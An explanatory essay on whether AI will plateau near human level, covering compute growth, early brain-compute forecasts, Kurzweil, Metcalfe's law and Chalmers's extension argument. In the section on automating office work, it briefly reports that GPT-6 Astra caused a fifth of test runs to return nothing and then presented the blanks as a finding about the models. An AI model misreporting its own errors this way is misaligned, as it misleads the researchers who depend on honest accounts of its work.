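# Would AI plateau near human level? Computing growth and the economic case for rapid growth beyond it

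## What would a plateau near human level be?

A plateau would be a lasting stop, or near stop, in the growth of artificial intelligence (AI) capability. AI has grown more capable over the past decade as developers have given it more computing power. Some people expect a plateau near human level, partly because AI systems learn so much from what people have written and judged. An older argument against a plateau is that computing power grows exponentially, that human ability is not a natural limit for machines, and that machines able to do human work would make the economy grow much faster than it does now. Several terms in this dispute have more than one meaning, and who is right depends on which meaning is used.

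### Compute and effective compute

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A machine doing a billion billion operations a second would take about sixteen years to do that many.

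Developers need compute both to train a model and to run it. In training, they adjust the billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs fit a large body of data or score well on practice tasks. The result is a file that is easy to copy. Running the model then takes compute for every answer. More compute at this stage allows more copies to work at once or each copy to reason longer before answering, which can improve the answer, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. Better software and better-suited chips also get more out of the compute available for running models. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that capacity for running AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity itself had grown 2.6-fold.

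Raw FLOP counts leave out improvements in software. Algorithmic efficiency covers these: it rises when a developer can reach a fixed level of performance with less compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some chosen date. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, split its yearly growth into three factors. A dollar of hardware buys about 1.5 times more calculation each year. (This is price-performance. People often call the trend Moore's law, though strictly that law concerns the number of transistors on a chip.) Spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and software has become about three times as efficient each year. The factors multiply:

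1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold a year, and warn that the uncertainty in each factor compounds as well.

According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), training GPT-4 took roughly 10,000 times as much physical compute as training GPT-2 had four years earlier. Threefold software gains each year over that period multiply that by about 80, so effective compute rose some 800,000-fold. Including the refinements that developers make after the main training run brings the figure closer to ten million.

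### Human level is a band

Human-level AI usually means AI that is about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues call this "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and specify the median person. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues instead require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, as described in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", as summarised in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), has a series of levels (emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman) marked by percentiles of human performance, with a separate scale for breadth across tasks.

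*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects "human-level" as a definition. People differ in ability, schooling and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks or way to combine the results. The phrase therefore describes a sociological comparison, not a property of a system. This objection seems correct, but it matters less for the question of a plateau than for the theory of intelligence, because asking whether AI will stall near human level requires only a rough region of ability, and we have one.

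AI systems also have uneven abilities. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), the AI systems had broadly similar strengths and weaknesses. They were strongest at semantic memory (knowledge of facts and meanings), language and social cognition. Their weakest areas included planning actions and object permanence, the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. Genewein and colleagues cite a case in which AI moved Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Yet when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Genewein and colleagues therefore expect the first AI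 with median human ability on most tasks to already be superhuman on many of them.

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people across virtually all fields, so a program that excels only at Go does not qualify. Genewein and colleagues set an unusually high bar: a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology. They limit the technology because the experts could otherwise build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem. An AI could be far more capable than the typical person and still fall well short of this bar, for example by equaling the best expert in every field but exceeding none. A plateau "near human level" could fall anywhere from the typical person to the best experts, and some of the AI's abilities could be well above the rest.

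### Three shapes of growth

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises as the quantity grows, so the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. S-shaped growth starts out much like exponential growth and then slows as it nears a ceiling. The illustrative curves below all start at 1 and pass through 2 in year 5. With t for the year, they are 2^(t/5), 1/(1 − t/10) and 4/(1 + 3 × 3^(−t/5)).

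| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-shaped (ceiling 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.25 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 3.03 | 5.00 | 2.64 |
| 9 | 3.48 | 10.00 | 2.83 |
| 10 | 4.00 | infinite | 3.00 |
| 20 | 16.00 | no value | 3.86 |

For the first five years the columns differ by at most about a tenth, a gap that noisy data could easily hide. Nobody expects a real quantity to become infinite, and Genewein and colleagues note that frictions usually bend hyperbolic growth into an S-curve long before the critical date. That leaves open how high the curve rises before it levels off.

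A dispute over METR's data shows the difficulty. METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the AI completes with 50% success. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reports a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4. METR fitted an exponential to the horizons of successive models. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models from the same data and placed its inflection point, where the curve stops steepening, at 6 June 2025. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's. The comparison somewhat favours the S-curve because it has an extra parameter and the two fits minimised different errors. Ge and colleagues conceded that data alone could not rule out either shape.

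Later models have counted against the particular curve Ge and colleagues proposed. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, so horizons of an hour or two in mid-2025 implied a ceiling of a few hours. In November 2026 METR updated its measurements with tasks that take people far longer than the original ones. According to Newsroom America, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found no levelling off, and some capabilities were still on an exponential path. This is still compatible with Ge and colleagues' more general idea, which is to model capability as a product of S-curves, one for basic language models and another for models trained to reason at length. Such a product can look exponential as long as a new breakthrough takes over when the last one flattens, and it levels off when the breakthroughs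 stop.

The shape of AI progress on a graph also depends on what the vertical axis measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, has risen in a straight line since late 2024, by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Time horizons have curved sharply upwards over the same period. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that these are essentially the same picture with a different axis, because capability has no agreed unit. We can use test scores to tell which of two models is better, but seldom by how much.

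If Lewis is right, "progress is slowing" and "progress is accelerating" are both weaker claims than they sound. A plateau in the strict sense is better defined, because if new models stop being better than old ones, scores will stop rising on every scale that ranks models correctly. The tests must be hard enough, though, because scores stop at 100% whether or not the models have stopped improving.

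### Compute, capability and output can part ways

People who say that AI will "hit a wall" may mean that compute will stop growing, that capability will stop growing, or that economic growth will not speed up. Each of these could happen without the other two.

If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers could still find better algorithms and get more out of the hardware they had. According to Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, the key question about an "intelligence explosion" is whether AI that improves AI could keep progress accelerating even with compute held fixed. In practice, though, algorithmic progress may depend partly on growth in compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its extrapolated efficiency gains (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes in how developers build and train language models, both of which help more at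 larger scale. If that holds generally, a halt in compute growth would slow software progress as well.

Capability could also stall while compute keeps growing, for instance if bigger models stopped being better. The economic effects might still be large. Genewein and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that growth in hardware spending cannot last. Cheaper chips and more efficient software would still cut the compute cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford work that only a few laboratories can afford now, even if no model were more capable than today's. Genewein and colleagues call this "cognitive industrialization", and add that tasks that still need people could then become the bottleneck.

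Tests on ordinary office work give some evidence for the third possibility, rising capability without faster growth. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and graded them by the standards for employees. The best models met 65% of the criteria on average, which the paper counts as failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the blanks as a finding about the models being tested. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, and none met the employee standard.

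A model can therefore improve at a task for years and save little labour until it is reliable enough that nobody has to check its work. One task in the original set, making a basic chart, did reach that point, and Epoch has partly automated that step. The need for checking explains well why output would lag behind capability, but it would not explain why growth never sped up. For that, some indispensable tasks would have to stay slow however good AI became at the others.

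### The argument in five premises

The case for AI that passes human level and transforms the economy has five premises. Each has its own objections.

1. Effective compute will keep growing by large factors for years. Shortages of electricity, chips or money would break this premise, and so would a deliberate slowdown.
2. More effective compute will keep buying more capability. Critics reply that returns diminish, that good training data will run out, or that today's kind of neural network cannot go all the way.
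3. Nothing at or near human level stops the rise. The main objection is that AI learns from human writing and human judgment, and may inherit their limits.
4. AI at or above human level can replace people in nearly all work, research included. Uneven abilities count against this, as does work that depends on handling the physical world.
5. Replacing labour on that scale would make output grow much faster. In the strongest versions growth becomes explosive, about ten times faster than today, which economists usually put at 30% a year or more. Opponents answer that the slowest indispensable tasks would limit the total, and that new ideas get harder to find.

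An objection to one premise often leaves much of the argument intact. If human data limited each AI system to human level, premise 3 would be false, but cheap copies of such a system could still do an enormous amount of work, and premises 4 and 5 would apply to them. Someone who rejects only premise 5 can accept that superintelligence is coming and still expect ordinary economic growth.

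## How did the argument from growing computer power arise, and how did its forecasts fare?

The idea that machines would surpass human ability and keep improving is older than the forecasts of computer power now associated with it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought that such a machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century, and that it would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". In a passage reproduced by organism.earth, he guessed that computers would pulse about a million times faster than the brain but would still need to do very many things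 in parallel.

Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, added prices. He guessed that hardware with the computing power of one human brain cost about $10 million in 1985, and that the price would halve every four years. Ten thousand such machines, which he thought would roughly match all the world's creative computer scientists, would have cost $100 billion. Forty years later, in 2025, they would cost about $100 million. At that point, he supposed, the machines would start to speed up the fall in prices. His model has two equations:

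dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers, and A is set so that a community of constant size would double x every four years. The first equation describes how spending adds researchers, and the second describes how researchers make computing cheaper. Combined, they give hyperbolic growth. With spending of $10 million a year, c reaches infinity after about 11 years, or around 2036 on his figures.

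Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop being valid somewhere near that date, and predicted a hundredfold increase instead. He admitted that computing had kept getting cheaper only because radically new technologies kept appearing, and that expecting more of them was a matter of faith. His forecast for software was much vaguer. He considered a general theory of problem solving the main bottleneck, and thought it might take anywhere from 1 to 50 years.

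The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, used the hardware trend to forecast when superhuman intelligence would arrive. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The forecast could fail, he wrote, if single neurons compute far more than most people think. Engineers in the early 2000s would then be unable to automate the design of ever more complex chips, and hardware would level off. Some computers would be very powerful, but none would "wake up". This scenario depends on how much computing a brain does, and estimates of that varied enormously.

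### How much computing does a brain do?

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started his calculation from the retina, because researchers understood what it does and had written programs that do something similar. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) sets out the calculation in four steps.

1. The retina sends about a million edge and motion detections down the optic nerve, roughly ten times a second.
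2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions a second.
4. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10^14.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its chess chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running about 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support for the estimate, because one ten times higher would have implied that Kasparov applied a three-hundredth, which sounds about as plausible.

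The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, counted signals instead. He took 10^11 neurons, 5 × 10^3 synapses (connections) for each neuron, 100 signals a second at each synapse and 5 bits in each signal:

10^11 × (5 × 10^3) × 10^2 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17

He wrote this as 10^17 operations a second and treated it as close to an upper bound. The brain seems highly redundant, with large pools of neurons firing together so that a signal rises above the noise. A program that reproduced what a pool of a thousand neurons does, without simulating each one, could need a thousandth of the computing, which would bring the requirement down to Moravec's figure.

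| Estimate | Method | Operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, early 1970s | Switching operations in the brain | 10^12 |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | Retina, scaled by number of neurons | 10^13 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections × 200 calculations a second | 2 × 10^16 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Signals at synapses | 10^17 |
| Bostrom, 2005 | Detailed simulation of neurons, as in the Blue Brain project | 2 × 10^19 |

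The last row gives the computing power needed to copy a great deal of biology, much of which may be irrelevant to intelligence. Even without it, the estimates range from 10^12 to 10^17, a factor of 100,000. Computing power would take between 17 and 25 years to grow that much at the doubling times that Bostrom considered. People who made these forecasts tended not to worry about the differences, because a tenfold error moves the date by only three to five years on an exponential trend, but the range spans five tenfold steps.

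Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that in the late 1970s he thought a supercomputer could reach 10^12, his estimate for the brain at the time, in about twenty years, given the kind of effort that went into weapons laboratories. The hardware forecast was accurate, since the fastest machine of December 1997 did 1.5 × 10^12. By then, however, he had raised his estimate for the brain a hundredfold.

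### Moore's law and the hardware record

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years from then on. Others soon used the term "Moore's law" for growth in processor speed, and Bostrom proposed applying it to computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, since engineers might find ways to increase that without shrinking transistors. Measured this way, the trend is older than the chip. By Moravec's figures, the computing power that a fixed sum could buy rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, mostly through better mechanical and electromechanical calculators, and then a millionfold between 1940 and 1980.

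In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were approaching 3 micrometres, many engineers warned that random variation in the materials, heat and interference between wires would soon stop further shrinking. Moravec recounts that research laboratories had had solutions to these problems for years, and that manufacturers adopted them once they needed to. Worries arose again in 1996, when the cost of a new chip factory was approaching a billion dollars and details were nearing 0.1 micrometres. Moravec was right to discount these later worries at the time, but two mistaken predictions are weak evidence that the next one will also be wrong.

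Bostrom started from the December 1997 machine that ran at 1.5 teraops (1.5 × 10^12 operations a second) and asked when supercomputers would match the brain if speed doubled every 12 or every 18 months. Reaching 10^14 operations a second requires a 67-fold increase, or about 6.1 doublings.

| Target (operations a second) | Doublings needed | Date at 12 months each | Date at 18 months each | Bostrom's dates |
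|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 6.1 | January 2004 | January 2007 | 2004–2008 |
| 10^17 | 16.0 | December 2013 | December 2021 | 2015–2024 |
| 2.5 × 10^17 | 17.3 | April 2015 | December 2023 | – |

His dates for the upper estimate fit the unrounded product, 2.5 × 10^17, better than the 10^17 that he printed.

The forecast did well. In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14, inside his first window. The TOP500 list, which ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a standard set of equations, put the American machine Summit at 1.2 × 10^17 in June 2018 and Japan's Fugaku at 4.2 × 10^17 in June 2020. Both dates fall inside the second window. From 1997 to Summit, the record speed doubled every 15 months on average. Record machines also became more expensive, so computing power per dollar grew more slowly.

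A later version of the forecast came even closer, partly by luck. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom (2000) started from IBM's plan for a machine doing 10^15 operations a second by about 2005. Assuming a cautious doubling time of two years, he concluded that supercomputers would reach 10^17 before 2019. The fastest supercomputer in 2005 reached only about a quarter of the speed IBM had planned, but supercomputers then improved faster than he had assumed, which nearly made up for the shortfall.

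In his 1998 paper, Bostrom doubted that Moore's law had much predictive power beyond about 2012. He thought progress might continue after that, but that forecasters could no longer use the law to argue that it would. They would have to look at what was physically feasible and accept wider uncertainty. He also noted that a new chip took about 400 engineers, that a modern factory could cost over $2 billion, and that funding on this scale would level off sooner or later. The success of the 10^17 forecast doesn't show that he was too cautious, because he had explicitly allowed for the trend to continue.

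Moravec argued that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of real people were available, so human-like machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. He expected that to happen in the 2020s. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, which went on sale in October 2022 at $1,599, does about 8 × 10^13 arithmetic operations a second at 32-bit precision. If we count each arithmetic operation as one instruction, which favors the card, the forecast was about right.

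### The software came later

None of this hardware produced human-level AI when it arrived. When Bostrom announced in 2005 that computers had passed the lower estimate of the brain's computing power, he added that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. He repeated this in 2008 and put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. AI with anything like general ability came with the large language models of the 2020s, at least fifteen years after Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's figure.

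Most of these writers had expected some delay between the hardware and human-level AI. Vinge thought that writing the software would involve many false starts, so machines would probably need to be substantially more powerful than brains before anyone succeeded. Bostrom allowed up to ten years for AI researchers to get access to machines as fast as the record holders. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec predicted that robots with 10^14 instructions a second would begin to rival human intelligence in 2050, decades after the hardware.

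One reason for the delay is that the brain estimates cover only the computing needed to run a finished mind, not to train it. A computer doing 10^17 operations a second would need about 160 years to train Grok 4, and one doing 10^14 would need about 160,000 years. So a computer that matched the brain's speed on either estimate could not have trained such a model in any useful time, even if someone had known how. Moravec partly foresaw this, as he expected factories to train robot software on computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the ones inside the robots, and then copy the results into every robot.

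The early forecasts were less accurate about method. Bostrom thought the most promising route was to learn the brain's basic principles from neuroscience, which he guessed would take about fifteen years. He was sceptical of backpropagation, the standard way of training artificial neural networks, because it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but did not seem to scale. Developers now use it to train models with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers. More computing power turned out to help solve the software problem. This supports the general argument from hardware, but it also means that matching the brain's raw speed was never the right milestone.

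A historical argument supports the same view. From the 1960s to the late 1980s, Moravec and other robotics researchers worked with computers that stayed at about a million instructions a second, because their budgets shrank as fast as computing got cheaper. Bostrom concluded that the failures of those decades were no evidence against AI, since the hardware was about as powerful as an insect's nervous system. I think this is mostly right, although one could use it to excuse any failure until computers reached one's preferred estimate of the brain's computing power.

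### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the boldest version of the argument in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). Bostrom treated Moore's law as a trend that might end, while Kurzweil saw it as one instance of a much more general pattern. He argued that any evolutionary process, including technology, speeds up because it uses the products of one stage to create the next. Engineers, for example, use today's computers to design tomorrow's. People also spend more on improving computing as it becomes more useful.

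He gave a simple model. Suppose that computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows in proportion to V. Then

dV/dt = kV

which is ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computing, N, also grows exponentially, the equation becomes

dV/dt = kNV

Now the percentage growth rate of V is kN, which itself rises exponentially. Kurzweil called this double exponential growth. Unlike in Solomonoff's equations, V never reaches infinity at a finite date, but it grows much faster than Moore's law predicts.

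As evidence, Kurzweil plotted 49 famous calculators and computers from the twentieth century. Calculations per second per $1,000 doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The machines belonged to five successive hardware paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each time a paradigm approached its limits, the next took over. Kurzweil expected Moore's law in the strict sense to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to become the sixth paradigm.

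His list of "famous" machines is not a random sample, since a machine may be famous because it was unusually fast for its time. But the upward bend does not depend on his selection, because it also appears in Moravec's graph of 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. A more serious problem is that the bend depends heavily on the last few points. Both men saw doubling times fall to about a year in the 1990s, and Moravec noted that competition in the industry had intensified. A burst of competition can speed up progress for a decade without changing its long-run rate.

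Critics also point out that exponential growth usually turns into an S-curve. Rabbits in Australia, for example, multiply until they run short of food and space. Kurzweil used this example himself and accepted that each hardware paradigm follows an S-curve. But he claimed that new paradigms keep replacing old ones, so overall growth stays exponential, and that human ingenuity does not run out as grass does. Ge and colleagues' product of S-curves for AI capability has the same structure and the same weakness. Four past shifts to a new paradigm make a fifth more likely, but they do not guarantee that it will come on time or that the new paradigm will improve as fast as the old one.

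We can now test the acceleration that Kurzweil predicted. The formula he fitted to the twentieth century gives about 2.5 × 10^9 calculations a second per $1,000 in 2000 and about 10^16 in 2023, an increase of roughly four million times. He therefore forecast that $1,000 would buy his brain estimate of 2 × 10^16 around 2023. Genewein and colleagues report growth of 1.5 times a year for recent hardware, which would compound to an increase of only about 11,000 times over 23 years.

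The RTX 4090 also falls short of the forecast. It does about 5 × 10^13 operations a second per $1,000 at 32-bit precision, some 400 times fewer than predicted. But Kurzweil was counting the simpler calculations that neural networks need, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. The card is about eight times faster at the 8-bit precision that suits neural networks, which still leaves it about 50 times short.

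Computing power per dollar has kept growing exponentially, but its growth rate has not kept rising. It now doubles about every 20 months, slower than in the 1990s. This weakens the broader argument less than it may seem, because Bostrom and Moravec needed only steady exponential growth. It does count against Kurzweil's feedback model, in which better computers and larger budgets should have kept raising the growth rate. Spending on computing rose enormously over these years, but growth did not speed up, probably because each further improvement in chips took more effort than the last. Kurzweil's equations have no term for that increasing effort.

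His economic forecast did worse. In the same essay he argued that the US economy could safely grow faster than 3.5% a year. FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a post from an American think tank, finds that growth exceeded that rate in only two years from 2002 to 2024, namely 2004 and 2021. Growth in 2021 was a rebound from the pandemic recession.

### Networks of computers

Some versions of the argument add that computers become more powerful when people connect them. Vinge suggested that a large network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence. Bostrom, more modestly, treated pooled computers as an extra reason to expect computing power to keep growing, and left them out of his forecast. In 1997 one project hoped to reach 10 teraops, almost seven times the speed of the fastest supercomputer, by borrowing idle time on 100,000 volunteers' computers. Pooling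 works well for jobs that split into independent pieces, such as trying every possible key to a code, and less well when the pieces must keep exchanging results.

Pooling of this kind at best adds up the speeds of the machines. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of the Ethernet system for linking computers, claimed a faster increase for the value of a network. Under Metcalfe's law, that value rises with the square of the number of users. Each of n users can connect to n − 1 others, so there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, and ten times as many users means about a hundred times as many pairs.

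Metcalfe (2006), in *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networks*, explains that he used the idea around 1980 to persuade customers to build networks large enough to be worth having. If each user costs C to connect and a network of n users is worth A × n², its value equals its total cost when n = C/A. If C is $100 and A is $1, the network breaks even at 100 users. He then combined this with Moore's law. If the cost of a connection halves every two years, so does the number of users a network needs to pay for itself.

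Odlyzko and Tilly (2005), in *A refutation of Metcalfe's Law*, replied that the value of a network with n users grows more like n log n. Metcalfe's formula treats all connections as equally valuable, but most people would pay nothing to be able to call most strangers. If your second most useful contact is worth half as much as your first, your third a third as much, and so on, the total value to you is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows like the logarithm of n. Adding this up over n users gives n log n.

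If a network grows from 1,000 users to a million, its value rises a millionfold under Metcalfe's law but only 2,000-fold under n log n. CNET News (2005), in *Researchers*, gives another example, in which two networks of 1,048,576 members each merge. That number is 2^20, so under n log n, with logarithms to base 2, the separate networks are worth a total of 2 × 2^20 × 20, or about 41.9 million units, and the merged network is worth 2^21 × 21, or about 44.0 million. The merger adds 5% to the total value, whereas under Metcalfe's law it would double it.

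Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly (2006) say in *Metcalfe's Law Is Wrong* that the square law helped justify the dot-com boom, in which companies pursued growth and neglected profit on the theory that value would outpace costs. Metcalfe conceded that nobody had tested his law numerically, that it applied mostly to small networks, and that the value of each connection might fall once a network became very large. He challenged his critics to test their own formula on real data.

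When researchers did run such tests, the results appeared to favour him. *Tencent and Facebook Data Validate Metcalfe's Law* found that the square law fitted about a decade of figures from the two companies much better than n log n did. But Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Facebook and Tencent Data Fit a Cube Law Better than Metcalfe's Law*, used newer data and found that the cube of the number of users fitted better still. The higher exponent in the later data suggests that something besides the number of users affected income. Both companies were getting better at selling advertising and other services while they grew, and a fit of income against users cannot separate that improvement from the effect of having more users.

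These laws describe what a network is worth to its users, which can be a great deal even if the network is no more intelligent than its parts. The closest thing to a network law for AI is in an afterthought to Solomonoff's 1985 paper. He wrote that two scientists working separately get about twice as much done as one, but that scientists who communicate very well get far more done than that. Speech is slow and leaves out much of what people know, whereas the parts of a large machine could share everything in full detail. A machine with n times the computing power of one person might therefore be much more than n times as productive in science. Solomonoff offered no measurements and did not account for the resources that coordination uses.

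## Why would AI not stop at human level?

The hardware forecasts estimated when computers would match the brain, but they do not explain why AI would go on to exceed it. The usual explanation is that human intelligence is at its current level by an accident of evolution, and that nothing about machines would make AI stop there. The argument has three premises.

1. Biology limited human intelligence. A baby's head must fit through its mother's pelvis, the adult brain runs on about 20 watts, and nerve signals travel at about 120 metres a second at most.
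2. Machines do not share these limits. A data centre can fill several buildings and draw hundreds of megawatts, and signals in optical fibre travel over a million times faster than signals in nerves.
3. No other obstacle to machine intelligence lies at about the same level.

If all three are true, a plateau near human level would be a coincidence.

The first two premises are strong. Skull size and energy may have mattered less than the premise implies, and extra intelligence may have stopped helping our ancestors raise more children. That would not hold machines back either. But these premises only show that machines have room for more hardware. More hardware does not guarantee more intelligence, since an elephant's brain weighs over three times as much as ours.

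The third premise is mostly an assumption. There could be an obstacle near human level, for instance because AI learns from human work. Problems might also become much harder just beyond what people can solve. Results in some fields count against that idea. Go programs became much better than the best human players. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 AI agents directed by mathematicians at OpenAI settled a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026.

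The argument that stopping at human level would be a coincidence works well against a natural ceiling at that level, but poorly against a halt that happens to come soon. It relies on the idea that the stopping point could fall anywhere in the range of possible intelligence, but AI is passing through the human range now. If the money or electricity for new data centres ran out next year, AI would stop near human level whatever the limits of intelligence are.

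### Chalmers's extension argument

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, based his version on how people would build the machine. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. For a plateau near human level, the step that matters is from AI to AI+:

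1. If people create AI, they will do so by an extendible method, meaning one that they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems.
2. Soon afterwards, they will be able to extend the method.
3. Extending it will produce AI+.

Chalmers thought that premises 2 and 3 followed from the definition of "extendible", which left only premise 1 to defend. Human reproduction is not an extendible method. It creates human-level intelligence, but he observed that getting better at it would not make our babies geniuses. Brain emulation, which simulates a particular brain in software, may not be extendible either, because beyond a certain point improving the emulation only makes it match the same brain more closely. Direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look extendible, since engineers can usually improve a program, a learning algorithm or a selection process.

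Machine learning turned out to be the method that worked, and developers have kept improving it, so premise 1 looks stronger now than it did in 2010. Premise 3 is weaker than Chalmers suggested. By definition, extending the method gives a more intelligent system, but there is a wide gap between an average person and the most intelligent one. Crossing it could take many rounds of improvement, and these could get smaller. Chalmers considered such a case for machines that design their successors: a gain of 10% might be followed by gains of 5%, 2.5% and so on. Together these come to

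1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.21

so the series would never get more than about 21% above its starting point, however long it went on. He called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but thought it at least as likely that a 10% gain would lead to breakthroughs and a bigger gain next time.

He also considered whether humans might sit on a local peak, where every small change to the design makes it worse. He replied that intelligence can vary in so many ways that some upward path probably exists, and that designers can also leap to a quite different design. Another worry was that some abilities might improve without improving the ones we care about. For example, AI could become much better at programming but no better at science or at making peace. This is more of a concern now than when he wrote, because today's models have very uneven abilities.

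Chalmers claimed only that AI+ would follow "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a shortage of resources, a lack of interest in building them or active efforts to prevent it. He thought the last two, which concern motives, were the most likely. When he raised the subject at the West Point military academy, cadets and staff agreed that the US government would probably not block such research, because blocking it would make a foreign power more likely to get there first. The exception for defeaters makes his argument easier to defend but less useful as a forecast, because predicting whether AI will pass human level also requires estimating how likely a war, a shortage or a ban is.

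### What machines gain from more compute

Chalmers does not count a mind as more intelligent just because it runs faster. Genewein and colleagues take a broader view and list six advantages of digital minds that grow with compute.

Two of the six advantages are faster reading and faster thinking. Language models can take in several books in seconds, while a typical person needs about seven hours to read one book of 100,000 words. More compute can also speed up a model's thinking, either by shortening each step or by running more steps in parallel. The third advantage is memory. Models have already memorised large parts of the internet, and their working memory could become far larger than ours. The fourth is that an AI can move to another computer, perhaps while it is running, so it can benefit from better hardware as soon as someone builds it.

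Exact copying is probably the most important of the six. Each human scientist takes more than twenty years to raise and train. Developers can copy an AI along with everything it has learned, start more copies when there is work, and pause them when there is none. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a developer could run about 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by taking compute from other jobs, or within weeks by installing new hardware.

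The last advantage is shared learning. During training, each copy can calculate how the model's internal numbers should change to fit the data that copy has seen. Developers average these changes and apply the result to every copy. A thousand copies can each study a different book and produce a single model that has learned from all of them, whereas people would have to explain their books to one another. One limit is that a record of someone else's decisions does not always contain enough information to learn how to make good ones.

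Digital minds may also have disadvantages. Analog hardware could in principle use less energy than digital hardware. Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep abstractions because they communicate so slowly, and that machines with fast input and output may not need to.

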